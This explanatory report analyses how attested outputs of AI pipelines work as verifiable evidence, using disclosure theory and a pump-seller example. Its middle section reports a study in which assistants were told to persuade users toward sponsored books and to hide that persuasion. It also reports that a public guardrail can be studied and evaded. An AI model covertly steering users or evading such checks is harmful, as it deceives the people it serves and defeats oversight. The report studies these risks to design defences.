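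In the earlier product example, a "good" report justified a purchase if the seller's pipeline praised every good product and no more than one in three bad ones. A few tests would be enough to show that a pipeline praises bad pumps this rarely. If it praised bad pumps one time in three or more, the chance that eight bad pumps would all get a "bad" report would be at most (2/3)⁸, or 3.9 percent.

This calculation assumes that the eight pumps are a random sample of the bad pumps that customers ask about, and that the pipeline handles the auditor's questions the same way as customers' questions. A score on thousands of MMLU questions meets neither condition. An auditor should therefore test the complete pipeline on real pumps of known quality, and the certificate should list the hashes of everything in it. Even then, the result would not cover a new type of pump.

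### What happens after an update

An update to the program or the weights produces a new hash, which the old approval does not cover. A verifier cannot tell from the hash whether the developer corrected a spelling mistake or replaced the whole model, so a strict verifier has to reject the new version until someone approves it.

Waiting for a review before installing a security patch leaves a known weakness open. Outsiders need the patch's source code to reproduce the build, but one developer told Wilde and colleagues that publishing it promptly lets attackers exploit the weakness before users have updated. With a public log, the operator can install the patch immediately and reviewers can examine it afterwards, but until they do, buyers rely on code that no independent reviewer has checked.

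Reports from Intel's TEEs also identify the key that signed the software, so a buyer could instead accept any program signed with the developer's key. Updates would then cause no interruption, but the buyer would be trusting the developer's word again.

Approvals also have to expire. If a vulnerable version stays on the approved list, the seller can keep running it and pass every check. Imamura explains that when a chip maker revokes a faulty firmware version, build and test certificates signed under that version also become invalid, and someone has to repeat the build or test on updated machines. If the build is not reproducible, repeating it may produce a different measurement, and the operator then has to install the new program.

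Some updates leave the program's hash unchanged. Imamura gives the example of a shared library on the same machine, which can change without altering the program that uses it. The attestation therefore has to cover the surrounding software too.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, and PAL\*M can prove that a new model came from an approved one through a particular training run on particular data. The old test score applies only to the old weights, so the buyer needs a new evaluation. Running one takes little time once the test exists. In Chantasantitam and colleagues' experiment, a signed MMLU evaluation of Llama-3.1-8B took about eight minutes.

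## Attested outputs as evidence a sender may show or withhold

Even if the signature is genuine, the hashes match the certificate, and an auditor has tested the complete pipeline, the seller still decides whether the buyer sees the report. This makes an attested report hard evidence in the economists' sense, and disclosure theory predicts when a seller will show such evidence and what a buyer should conclude if the seller withholds it.

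If P is the pipeline, x the input and r the output, an attested report proves that

P gave output r on input x

and not that r is true. How much it reveals about the pump depends on P's error rates. The simplest case is a pipeline that never makes a mistake, with an input that contains everything it needs. If the buyer knows all this, an attested "good" proves that the pump is good.

### The unravelling argument

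Two papers from 1981, one by Sanford Grossman and one by Paul Milgrom, explain why sellers might disclose everything without being required to. Suppose the pipeline gives each pump an accurate grade from 1 to 5, with all grades equally likely, and buyers order more pumps when they expect a higher grade. Showing the report costs nothing, and buyers know that every seller has one.

1. If all sellers stayed silent, buyers would expect the average grade, 3. Sellers with a 4 or 5 would get larger orders by showing their reports.
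2. Once they do, silence means a grade of 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2. Sellers with a 3 now gain by showing theirs.
3. Silence then means 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5, so sellers with a 2 show theirs as well.
4. Only sellers with a 1 are left, and silence no longer hides anything.

Economists call this unravelling. It happens because every seller gets a larger order by distinguishing itself from the sellers below it. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* points out that unravelling can stop early if the receiver has only a few possible actions.

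Suppose each buyer buys one pump if they expect its grade to be at least 4, and none otherwise. Suppose also that a seller can prove its grade is at least 3 without revealing the exact grade, as a zero-knowledge proof could in principle allow. Sellers with a 3, 4 or 5 can all prove this, and their average grade is 4, so buyers buy from all of them. A seller with a 5 has no reason to reveal more, because it already has the sale. Three pumps in five sell, compared with two in five if every grade were public.

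With only two quality levels, the seller can't use this trick, and the outcome is the same as with the laboratory certificate in the original product example. A buyer who sees no report assumes the pump is bad, so adoption is 1/2, below the commitment payoff of 2/3.

### Dye's case: the seller may have no report

Unravelling also requires buyers to be sure that the seller has a report to show. In 1985 Ronald Dye studied the case where a sender might have no evidence and the receiver cannot tell whether a silent sender has none or is hiding it. An honest pump seller could lack an attested report because, for example, its servers don't have the right chips or the documents about the pump are too long for a proof system.

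Take the graded pumps again, with buyers who can order any quantity, and suppose that only 80 percent of sellers have a report. Sellers with each grade and a report then make up 16 percent of the total. The silent sellers are the 20 percent without a report, whose average grade is 3, and those who hide a low grade. The average grade among them is

(0.2 × 3 + 0.16 × 1 + 0.16 × 2) ÷ (0.2 + 0.16 + 0.16) ≈ 2.1

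Sellers with a 1 or 2 are better off hiding their reports, while those with a 3 or more show theirs, so unravelling stops partway. A seller with an excellent pump but no report gets the same order as a seller with a 2.1 would.

In the two-quality example, good pumps with a report make up 40 percent of the total, and these sell. The silent sellers have either a good pump and no report (10 percent of the total) or a bad pump (50 percent). The buyer's estimate after silence is therefore

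P(high | silence) = 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = 1/6

This is higher than the 0 in the earlier case but still far too low for a sale. Adoption falls from 1/2 to 2/5, and all the lost sales are of good pumps.

Missing reports can also help sellers of bad pumps, if buyers start out confident. Suppose buyers believe that 90 percent of pumps are good, so they would buy without any report, and that sellers with a "good" report always attach it. If 80 percent of sellers have a report, a pump sold without one is good with probability 0.18 ÷ 0.28, or 64 percent, and buyers refuse it. If only half of sellers have a report, the probability is 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or 82 percent, so buyers accept pumps without reports and every bad pump sells. Buyers start refusing these pumps once more than two thirds of sellers have a report. A bad seller therefore gains from the excuse "Our system does not support attestation" only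 while enough honest sellers can say the same.

### The same rules with a noisy pipeline

Suppose the seller instead uses the noisy pipeline from the running example, which reports "good" for every good pump and for one in three bad pumps. The buyer knows these rates. The seller runs the pipeline exactly once, on an input the seller cannot change, and may hide the result.

A seller that gets a "good" report shows it, which raises the buyer's estimate to 3/4, and the buyer adopts. If the seller shows nothing, the buyer knows that the pipeline ran and concludes that the report was "bad", so the estimate falls to 0. The pipeline reports "good" with probability 2/3, so the buyer adopts with the same probability. The seller gets its full commitment payoff without promising to disclose anything.

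A sender who may show or withhold an attested output falls under Kamenica and Gentzkow's theorem on senders who may conceal the result of a public experiment. The table compares the cases.

| Pipeline | Sellers with a report | Buyer's estimate after silence | Chance of adoption | Buyer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | All | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Accurate | 80% | 1/6 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
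| Noisy | All | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Noisy | 80% | 3/14 | 8/15 | 0 |

In every row, the signature is equally strong and the seller is equally free to withhold the report, but with the noisy pipeline the buyer's gain falls to zero. A seller that can choose which pipeline to have certified would prefer the noisy one, so a buyer has good reason to look up a certified pipeline's error rates.

The noise helps the seller because the pipeline makes the random choice. A seller whose run came out "bad" has no "good" report to show.

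*Persuasion with Verifiable Information* models this with random labels. In the pump example, each bad pump gets a random number between 0 and 1/2, and each good pump gets one between 1/2 and 1. The seller can make only true statements about the number. "My number is at least 1/3" is true of every good pump and one bad pump in three, the same pumps that the seller's best rule would recommend. The paper proves that with such labels, and a receiver who chooses between two actions, the sender can always reach its commitment payoff by using evidence.

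But if some sellers have no report, the noisy pipeline yields less than 2/3. Arieli and Stewart work out when a sender who sometimes cannot run any experiment can still do as well as a committed one. The buyer's estimate after silence has to match the lowest estimate in the commitment solution, even though some silent senders had nothing to show. In the pump example, that lowest estimate is 0. A few good pumps among the silent sellers raise the buyer's estimate after silence above 0, so the seller loses some sales if there is any risk of a missing report.

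The 2/3 also depends on the pipeline running only once, on a fixed input. If the seller could run the pipeline again after a "bad" report, or choose which documents it reads, a "good" report would no longer justify an estimate of 3/4.

### When evidence can replace commitment

Without random labels, evidence achieves the commitment payoff only if some best outcome under commitment has one fixed action in each state. The two-quality example fails this condition. For a sender whose preferences do not depend on the state, *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* adds a second condition: in that outcome, the sender must do at least as well in every state as it would by proving the state. Otherwise, a seller with an excellent pump would prove its quality rather than stay in the group the plan assigned it to.

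If the buyer can only buy or not buy, at least one best outcome always meets the second condition. The first condition holds in the example with five grades and a buyer who needs an average of 4. Even a committed seller could do no better than selling every pump graded 3 or higher, since adding any graded 2 would pull the average below 4.

The gap between evidence and commitment shrinks as the number of possible states grows. When the buyer's only choice is whether to buy, the gap disappears if quality varies continuously. If quality has a finite number of grades, the seller's loss from being unable to commit is always smaller than the prior probability of one borderline grade. With twenty equally likely grades, the seller would lose less than one sale in twenty. In the two-quality example, the borderline grade is a bad pump, which has a probability of 1/2, and the actual loss is 1/6.

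These results assume that the sender can prove any true statement about the state, however vague, but an ordinary receipt proves one exact output. To prove only that a grade is at least 3, the seller would need a pipeline that reports grades in suitable ranges, or a zero-knowledge proof about the range.

Ali, Kleiner and Zhang study senders who never gain by revealing everything, such as a customer dealing with a monopolist. If the customer proved the most it would pay, the monopolist would charge that price. According to Arieli and Stewart's summary, Ali and colleagues assume a continuous range of customer types and a rich set of possible evidence, and give conditions under which voluntary disclosure can come arbitrarily close to any pair of payoffs that some information structure could produce. This could matter for a program that buys for an employer and shows a supplier attested facts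 about the employer's needs.

### When the seller secretly chooses what to learn

In the examples so far, the seller knows the quality or runs a known pipeline. Escudé (2024), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, studies a sender who starts out as ignorant as the receiver and secretly chooses how to investigate. What the sender finds determines which messages it can send. For example, a seller might be able to get a certificate only if, after investigating, it puts the probability that the pump is good at 90 percent or more.

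Escudé shows that the receiver should then be as sceptical as the message allows. If the buyer took the certificate to mean 95 percent, the seller could switch to a slightly weaker test that more pumps would pass. Passing would still justify an estimate of 90 percent, so the seller would get the certificate more often without the buyer noticing. In equilibrium, the seller learns just enough to qualify, and the buyer assumes exactly that and so knows everything the seller found out. This holds as long as the best available certificate, read this sceptically, gets the seller a better response than no news.

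In the pump example, the certificate's threshold determines who benefits:

| Estimate needed for the certificate | Chance of adoption | Buyer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 2/3 | 0 |
| 90% | 5/9 | 1/3 |
| 100% | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A 60 percent certificate is worthless to the seller, because the buyer assumes the estimate is 60 percent and needs 75 percent to buy. A 75 percent certificate gives the seller its commitment payoff. Buyers do best when the seller can prove only conclusive good news, and Escudé proves that this holds generally for receivers who value information. The sender can be sure of its commitment payoff, whatever the prior and its preferences, only if each possible estimate has a message that no sender with a lower estimate could send.

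New evidence can even hurt the sender. In one of Escudé's examples, the sender earns 0 if the receiver's estimate is below 40 percent, 2 if between 40 and 80 percent, and 3 if higher. With a prior of 50 percent and no way to prove anything, the sender does nothing and earns 2. If a certificate becomes available to senders with an estimate of at least 90 percent, the receiver suspects that a silent sender tried for it and failed. The sender then has to seek the certificate, gets it five times in nine, and earns 5/3 on average. Attestation could likewise hurt a pump company whose customers used to buy without asking questions.

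Escudé assumes that outsiders can check a sender's findings more easily than the method used to reach them. Attestation makes the method easier to check than the findings, since a receipt identifies the program that ran but does not show what its output implies about the pump. If the buyer can look up that program's error rates, the seller can't pass off a weaker test as a stronger one. But suppose the seller's website shows only a badge meaning that some approved pipeline reported "good". By Escudé's reasoning, the buyer should then assume that the seller used the approved pipeline most likely to report "good" for a bad pump.

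### Commitment by the buyer

A separate group of papers studies whether the receiver benefits from commitment, as when a buyer binds itself in advance to a policy on which evidence it will accept. Glazer and Rubinstein, and later Sher, found that a receiver facing a sender with state-independent preferences does just as well without commitment. Hart, Kremer and Perry give further conditions under which this is true, as do Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman.

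These results concern the buyer's payoff and do not imply that evidence gives the seller its 2/3. They also take the available evidence as given, but in the pump case the seller may be able to choose between the accurate and the noisy pipeline. Unless the buyer has a binding policy, the seller uses the noisy pipeline, and the buyer accepts its reports and gains nothing on average. A binding policy of accepting only reports from the accurate pipeline would force the seller to use it, and the buyer would gain 1/2. A large company or public agency could set such a policy through its purchasing rules, but a single customer probably could not.

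### A laboratory test of commitment and verifiability

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) tested how people use commitment and verifiable messages. A computer drew one ball from an urn with one red and two blue balls. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour correctly, while the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. The sender could send "red", "blue" or a blank message.

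In each round, the sender first announced a rule that set the probability of sending each message for each colour of ball. The sender then saw the ball and could secretly change the rule. The final message followed the announced rule with 20, 80 or 100 percent probability, depending on the group. In half of the groups, senders could send any message. In the others, they could not name the wrong colour but could leave the message blank, so their messages were verifiable in the same way as an attested report. The 384 participants, all undergraduates at New York University, played 25 rounds each, with partners reshuffled after every round.

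Fréchette and colleagues measured how much information senders provided by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess that a perfectly rational receiver would make. It is 0 if the messages are useless and 1 if they reveal the colour every time. These are the averages from the last ten rounds:

| Messages | Chance that the announced rule applies | Predicted correlation | Observed correlation |
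|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | 20% | 1 | 0.90 |
| Verifiable | 80% | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Verifiable | 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Unverifiable | 20% | 0 | 0.00 |
| Unverifiable | 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Unverifiable | 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 |

As the theory predicts, commitment made senders more informative when they could lie and less informative when they could only conceal. Individual senders also went back on their announcements as predicted. In the 80 percent group with unverifiable messages, the correlation was 0.43 for the announced rules and 0.02 for the secret revisions. With verifiable messages, it rose from 0.83 for the announced rules to 0.99 for the revisions, because senders who saw a red ball now wanted to prove it.

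The theory predicted the size of these effects less well. Under full commitment, verifiability should make no difference. A sender with verifiable messages should send a blank message for every red ball and for half of the blue ones, which makes red just likely enough for the receiver to guess it. Few senders hid good news this thoroughly, and the correlation was 0.77 with verifiable messages, more than twice the 0.34 with unverifiable ones.

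Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to "commitment blindness", where some senders choose an announced rule as if it did not bind them. In the 80 percent groups, about 30 percent of strategies fitted this description when messages were unverifiable and 33 percent when they were verifiable. A statistical model that includes such senders and random mistakes reproduces 70 to 80 percent of the gap. The experiment cannot show whether these senders misunderstood commitment, misjudged the receivers or found the task too complicated.

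The receivers' behavior also partly explains the 0.77. They did not switch sharply from blue to red at an estimate of 1/2, so senders had to offer stronger evidence than the theory requires. Given receivers' actual behavior, senders with verifiable messages and full commitment would have earned the most at a correlation of 0.75, almost exactly what they provided. Senders with unverifiable messages would have earned the most at 0.60, well above their actual 0.34. Blindness therefore seems to have reduced earnings mainly for senders who could lie.

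The experiment gives a pump buyer some reason to expect sellers with attested reports to be more open than theory alone would suggest. But the participants were students with 25 rounds of practice, and a company that sells thousands of pumps has more time and money to learn what is profitable to hide. The participants also knew that every sender could prove the colour of the ball, whereas buyers may not know what a silent seller could have shown them. Even when buyers do know, they may not be suspicious enough of silence, as Jin, Luca and Martin found in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2021).

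## Prompts, retrieved documents and other inputs the attestation leaves out

A seller can run exactly the model that the auditor approved and still change its reports by changing what the model reads. Besides the buyer's question, the model reads the system prompt, any retrieved documents, and the results of tools such as a product database. The seller also controls settings such as the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. If c stands for one combination of all these, the certified model gives each report with probability

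P(report | quality, c)

so it has a different information structure for every c. A hash of the weights identifies this whole family of information structures, and the seller chooses among them.

Suppose that the seller has two prompts:

| Prompt | Good pump | Bad pump |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | always "good" | "good" one time in three |
| Favourable | always "good" | always "good" |

If the receipt covers the model and the output but not the prompt, a seller with a bad pump uses the favourable prompt, which raises its chance of a "good" report from 1/3 to 1. Every pump then gets a "good" report, so the buyer's estimate stays at 1/2 and adoption falls to 0. A seller who didn't know the pump's quality would also choose the favourable prompt, because it would sell more pumps on average if buyers acted on "good" reports.

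If the seller commits to the neutral prompt before learning the quality, and the buyer can check that the report came from that prompt, adoption returns to 2/3.

Putting the prompt's hash in the receipt is not quite the same as fixing the prompt in advance. Suppose a third of bad pumps have only bad seals, a third have only a bad motor, and a third have both faults. One prompt tells the model to assess the seals, and another tells it to assess the motor. Each prompt alone gives one bad pump in three a "good" report. But a seller that knows the fault can pick the prompt that misses it, and so gets "good" for two bad pumps in three. If buyers accept either prompt, then

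P(high | good) = 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3) = 3/5

which is too low for a sale, even though both prompts are accurate about what they assess and the receipt identifies the one used. Buyers can prevent this by accepting only one of the two.

The questions an assistant asks can have the same effect. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that tends to ask about the features where a favoured product is strong. The customer answers truthfully and the model follows the answers faithfully, but it can still recommend a less suitable product.

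Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how much instructions alone can change what people choose. Their 2,012 participants each picked an e-book, using either a search engine or an assistant running on one of five leading models. A random fifth of the books counted as sponsored. When the assistant listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8 percent of participants chose one. When the researchers told the same models to persuade, 61.2 percent did. When they also told the models to hide the persuasion, 40.7 percent did, and only 14.6 percent of participants reported noticing any bias. A certificate naming the model would have been the same in all three cases.

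The buyer's question is also an input, and it can counteract the seller's prompt. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority, as *AgenTEE* (2026) explains. But *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that adding about thirty tokens to the user's message removed the bias towards sponsored products in all twelve models tested, except when those products were harmful.

### Ten genuine reviews

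Now suppose the prompt is fixed and neutral, and the model judges a pump by its customer reviews. Every pump has ten genuine reviews, each signed by its author. A good pump has nine favourable reviews and a bad pump has four. The model reads three reviews and reports "good" if at least two are favourable.

If the model reads three reviews chosen at random, a good pump always gets a "good" report, because it has only one unfavourable review. For a bad pump, 40 of the 120 possible sets of three contain at least two favourable reviews, so it gets a "good" report one time in three. These error rates are the same as the neutral prompt's, and adoption is 2/3.

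If the seller chooses the reviews, it can always find three favourable ones, even for a bad pump. Every report is then "good" and adoption falls to 0. This happens even though the reviews' signatures are valid and the model has read the reviews correctly, and it would still happen if the receipt listed their hashes.

This is the disclosure problem with reviews in place of reports, since each review is hard evidence that the seller can show or withhold. Unravelling fails because three reviews are too few to distinguish a good pump from a bad one. If the limit were five, a seller with a good pump could show five favourable reviews, and no bad pump has that many.

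| Reviews the model reads | Chance of adoption | Buyer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Three at random | 2/3 | 0 |
| Three that the seller chose | 0 | 0 |
| Five that the seller chose, if the report gives the number favourable | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All ten, if the report gives the number favourable | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Buyers therefore do better when the model has room for more documents, even if the seller picks them. The seller of a new pump with only three reviews could not prove its quality this way, however good the pump was. That seller would be in the same position as Dye's honest sender who has no evidence to show.

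### What AEX signs

A request often passes through several companies' software before it reaches the model, and any of them can add to it. AEX, Guan's scheme for signing the link between a request and a response, is designed for this situation. It leaves the messages in their usual format and adds one field. In simplified form, the provider signs

Sign_provider(H(request, mode, nonce), H(response))

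The buyer's software chooses one of three binding modes, which determine how much of the request the first hash covers:

- **The whole request.**
- **Everything except certain named fields.** This allows a gateway to add a tracking number, for example.
- **Only certain named fields.** The hash also records which of these fields were absent, so a gateway cannot quietly add one that the buyer left out.

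When an answer arrives in pieces, AEX combines the hash of each piece with the hashes of the earlier ones. The buyer's software can then detect missing, altered or out-of-order pieces, or an answer that stops early.

Some rewriting is legitimate, because the seller's gateway may have to add a system prompt for the assistant to work. AEX lets each trusted company that rewrites the request sign a record of the change. If h₀ is the hash of the buyer's request and h₁ is the hash after the gateway has changed it, the gateway signs a record linking h₀ to h₁. The next company to make a change signs a record linking h₁ to h₂, and so on. The chain has to start at the buyer's request and end at the one the provider says it ran. Similar records cover changes to the answer, such as the removal of personal details.

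The pump buyer can learn from these records who changed the request, but not what they added. To confirm that the addition was the neutral prompt, the buyer would need the full text of the final request. A signature without any such records does not prove that the request was unchanged. A provider could add a favourable prompt and still produce a valid signature by signing only the buyer's original question with the response. Guan states that AEX does not prove the absence of hidden prompts, retrieval or policy systems.

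In Guan's tests with a simulated provider, AEX verification typically took about half a millisecond, or one millisecond with records of rewriting. AEX works well against a dishonest intermediary when the provider is honest. If the pump seller signs its own reports, AEX gives the buyer a record of what the seller claims to have done.

### A public filter around a private agent

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, assume that developers will keep their prompts secret. They prove something about the software around the prompt instead. A guardrail is a filter that checks an AI system's messages or actions against certain rules. In their design, a public program that contains the guardrail starts inside a TEE, and the TEE measures it. The developer's private agent, including its system prompt, loads afterwards and is not part of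 the measurement. The public program passes the agent's work through the guardrail, and the TEE signs

Sign_TEE(M, H(x, r))

where M is the measurement, x the user's message and r the response. The user can confirm that this guardrail checked this response, while the agent stays private.

The team tested the design on Amazon's cloud with an open-source agent called OpenClaw. Running inside the TEE made the guardrails and the agent's responses 25 to 38 percent slower. Signing added about 100 milliseconds per response, and checking the signature took 5 milliseconds. The server cost 19 US cents an hour, compared with about 1 cent for an ordinary one, mainly because the whole guardrail system has to fit in protected memory.

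Jin and colleagues warn that nobody should interpret or advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. Guardrails make mistakes. In the paper's tests, a safety filter caught only 54 percent of unsafe content, and a fact-checking guardrail caught 81 percent of false answers but also rejected 39 percent of true ones. Because the guardrail has to be public, a dishonest developer can also study it and find wording that gets past it.

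The pump example shows how much this matters. Suppose the seller secretly uses the favourable prompt, and the fact-checker blocks false and true praise at the rates in the team's tests. It then lets through 61 percent of "good" reports on good pumps and 19 percent of those on bad pumps. The buyer's estimate after a report that passes is

0.61 ÷ (0.61 + 0.19) = 76 percent

which is just enough for a sale. An attested filter can therefore make a report useful even when the prompt is secret and biased. But if the seller finds wording that raises the pass rate for bad pumps from 19 to 21 percent, the estimate drops below 75 percent and the buyer should ignore the report. The fact-checker's error rates come from general-knowledge questions, so its rates for pumps could also be quite different.

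The private agent might also attack the program that contains it, for example by running commands inside the TEE. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part to text such as prompts, which cannot run as code.

### Publishing the prompt and measuring every input

Publishing the prompt is the most direct remedy. Anyone with access to the model can then run it with that prompt and measure how often it praises bad pumps. Reading the prompt is not enough, because few people could predict from the wording how much it changes that rate. If an instruction to "mention the product's strengths" raised the rate of false praise from 33 to 40 percent, the buyer's estimate of the chance that the pump is good, after a "good" report, would fall from 75 to 71 percent, and the sale would be lost.

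A seller can keep its prompt private by including the prompt's hash in the signature, as in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. That design signs each party's input separately, so a review site and a pump seller could both supply confidential data.

A hash of the system prompt does not rule out further instructions elsewhere. The seller could keep the neutral prompt and put "always recommend this pump" in a retrieved document. To exclude this, the attestation has to cover everything that enters the program.

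Huang, Kao and colleagues, in *EXIA*, designed a system that does this. A more privileged part of the TEE receives each input first, hashes it, and only then passes it to the program. It keeps a running value

Eᵢ = H(Eᵢ₋₁, H(inputᵢ))

so that adding, removing, changing or reordering any input gives a different final value. A user who knows what the inputs should have been computes the expected value and compares the two. If they match, the program received nothing else. AEX cannot provide this guarantee.

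However, the person checking has to know every input. Huang and colleagues limit their system to public data, such as a published training set, and private data that the user supplied. A pump buyer who has not seen the seller's prompt and documents cannot compute the expected value, but an auditor with access to them could. They also built the system for a different purpose, which was to detect attacks that use malicious inputs to corrupt a program's memory.

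The overhead looks manageable. On an AMD server, hashing took about 1.5 milliseconds for every 4 kilobytes, so 20 kilobytes of prompt and documents would take less than 8 milliseconds. Training a small version of GPT-2 took 0.47 percent longer on another type of TEE. But Huang and colleagues tested inference only on two small image classifiers, where the overhead ranged from about 0.5 to 18 percent, so the figure for a large language model is unknown.

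### Proof of where web data came from

If the assistant reads reviews from an independent website, the buyer may want proof that the seller did not invent them. A saved transcript of the encrypted connection would not prove this, because the seller could have forged it.

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) uses "Web Proofs" to solve this problem. A third party called a notary helps set up the encrypted connection, so the seller cannot complete it alone. The notary never sees the contents but signs a cryptographic commitment to them. The seller can later reveal all or part of the exchange, and the buyer checks it against the notary's signature. The website does not have to change anything.

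Using a notary made calls to five language models take 16 to 77 percent longer for the first message in a conversation. By the 32nd message, calls took roughly two to eight times as long as they did without a notary, because each request contained the whole conversation so far. For public data such as prices, it was faster to send the request through a trusted execution environment (TEE) that signs what it receives, which added at most 18 percent to the time.

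A Web Proof shows that the website sent certain text, but not that the reviews are honest. The seller can also reveal only part of the page, so the proof might show three reviews out of ten. Grigor and colleagues partly address this with a public document that describes the agent and contains hashes of the functions that write each request and extract the data from each response. A buyer can then insist on a function that extracts every review. They acknowledge that a seller could still present old proofs or choose which outputs to reveal.

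How much a tool receipt proves depends on who signs it. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the agent signs a record of each tool call. This prevents the language model from inventing a result, because the model does not have the signing key. But the operator's software does, so the receipt does not protect against the pump seller. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the outside service that received the call signs the receipt. If the model consulted a testing laboratory's database, the laboratory would sign the answer, and the seller could not change it.

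### Rules that fix the retrieval

Many assistants find documents by semantic search, which represents each document as a list of numbers that captures its meaning and returns the documents whose numbers are closest to those of the query. Qiu, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *V3DB* that a search provider may want to suppress unfavourable items about a sponsor or answer from an old version of the collection. In their system, the provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to each version. If a customer challenges a result, the provider produces a zero-knowledge proof that the published search method gives that result when run on the committed version.

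*Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026) does the same for a more accurate and widely used search method, which follows links between similar items. When each item was represented by a short list of numbers, proving a search took 0.8 seconds for a collection of one million items and 2.0 seconds for 100 million, and the customer could check the proof in well under a tenth of a second. In a complete question-answering system with longer lists, the proof took 13.3 seconds, or 4.3 seconds with shortened lists that made the answers somewhat worse.

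Such a proof would rule out picking three favourable reviews by hand, but the seller has other options:

- **Leave reviews out of the collection.** Avramov and colleagues prove that the result is correct for the collection the provider committed to, and treat the quality of that collection as a separate matter. A seller could commit to a collection that contains only favourable reviews. It could also include all ten but add no links to the unfavourable ones, so that the search never reaches them.
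- **Use an old version.** Qiu and colleagues leave it to others to establish which version is current, for example through a public log. Their system also cannot force a provider to produce a proof.
- **Write a slanted query.** A search for "why customers love this pump" may find only favourable reviews, even in a complete collection.

A good retrieval rule therefore has to fix the collection and the query as well as the search method. Ideally, the review site would maintain and sign the collection, since the seller has a reason to leave reviews out. If the reviews are short enough, the simplest rule is to have the model read all of them. Otherwise, the rule could use the buyer's nonce to select a random sample, which would restore the 2/3 in the first row of the table, provided the seller cannot repeat the draw until it likes the result.

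### The case for secret prompts

Operators have some good reasons to keep their prompts secret. A prompt may have taken months of testing, and a competitor could copy it in seconds. Jin and colleagues consider system prompts proprietary knowledge and think requiring developers to open their agents to public audits is unrealistic. Secrecy can also protect the quality of the reports. If pump makers knew exactly how the assistant searched for and weighed reviews, they could write product pages to suit it, just as applicants could tailor their applications to the grant agency's scoring rules.

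A buyer needs to know how often the pipeline praises bad pumps when it uses the seller's prompt, and that the seller has not changed the prompt since the test. Neither requires the buyer to read the prompt. An auditor can read it in confidence, test the pipeline with it and publish the error rates next to a cryptographic commitment to the prompt. Each receipt must then show that the model used the committed prompt. Web Proofs can also hide a secret prompt while revealing the rest of an exchange, and a zero-knowledge proof could show that a hidden prompt has a certain property. Because the prompt can be attested without revealing its text, secrecy is a poor reason to leave it out of the attestation.

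The auditor's approach has two drawbacks. The buyer has to trust the auditor, and every edit to the prompt requires a new test, just as a change to the weights does. An operator that edits its prompt every week would have to test every week or use an older prompt for the reports it wants to certify.

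## Running the certified pipeline many times and showing one result

Suppose an auditor has approved the model, prompt and documents, and the receipt covers all three. The seller can still run the same prompt again. Because sampling is random, another run may give a different report, and the TEE signs that one too. The seller can then show only the report it likes best, with a valid receipt.

The certified pipeline in the running example reports "good" for every good pump and for one bad pump in three. If the seller secretly runs it three times, a bad pump gets at least one "good" report with probability

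1 − (2/3)³ = 19/27

or about 70 percent. A buyer who knows about the three runs and sees one "good" report should put the chance that the pump is good at

(1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/2 × 19/27) = 27/46 ≈ 0.59

This is below 3/4, so the buyer declines. A buyer who assumes the pipeline ran once still thinks the chance is 3/4 and buys.

| What the seller does | What the buyer assumes | True chance that a pump with a "good" report is good | Chance of adoption | Buyer's expected payoff |
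|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs once | One run | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Runs three times, shows the best | Three runs | 27/46 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs three times, shows the best | One run | 27/46 | 23/27 | −5/9 |
| Runs three times, shows all | Three runs | 27/28 (if all are "good") | 14/27 | 4/9 |

Extra runs are therefore harmful only if the seller can hide them. When the buyer sees all three reports, a bad pump passes only one time in 27, and the buyer does almost as well as they would with plain proof of quality.

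These figures assume that the pipeline's mistakes are independent from run to run. If the model misjudges the same third of bad pumps every time, running it again won't change its answers. Both kinds of pipeline can have an error rate of one in three, so an auditor should run the pipeline several times on each test pump and publish how often the answers differ.

### When the buyer does not know the number of runs

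In practice, a buyer would rarely know how often the seller had run the pipeline. Arieli and Stewart study this case in a model where chance determines how many experiments the sender can run, and only the sender knows the number. The receiver sees the results the sender chooses to show and the design of the experiments that produced them. Even so, the sender can get its full commitment payoff in some equilibrium, by using a stricter test than it would if it could run only one experiment.

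In their version of the product example, each run is the seller's last with probability r. If r is 1/2, half of sellers can run the pipeline once, a quarter twice, an eighth three times, and so on. The certified pipeline would fail here, because half of all bad pumps would end up with a "good" report, and the buyer's estimate would be only 2/3. Arieli and Stewart reduce the rate of false "good" reports from 1/3 to r/(r + 2), which is 1/5. A seller with a bad pump then gets nothing but "bad" reports with probability

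1/2 × 4/5 + 1/4 × (4/5)² + 1/8 × (4/5)³ + … = 2/3

One bad pump in three still ends up with a "good" report, so the buyer's estimate is 3/4 and adoption is 2/3, exactly as under commitment. The estimate would be 5/6 if the buyer took a "good" report from this stricter pipeline at face value, without allowing for hidden runs.

To make the right allowance, the buyer must know how the number of runs varies among sellers. If sellers could run the pipeline 20 times on average instead of twice (r = 1/20), five in six bad pumps would get a "good" report, and the correct estimate would be 55 percent.

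The result requires that the sender can always run at least one experiment and that the receiver has a "punishing" action. Such an action makes sense for the receiver under some belief, and the sender never prefers it, in any state, to the actions it gets under commitment. One always exists if the sender's preferences do not depend on the state. In the pump case, the punishing action is refusing to buy. If the seller showed a "good" report from a laxer pipeline, the buyer would see from the receipt that the pipeline was different and refuse.

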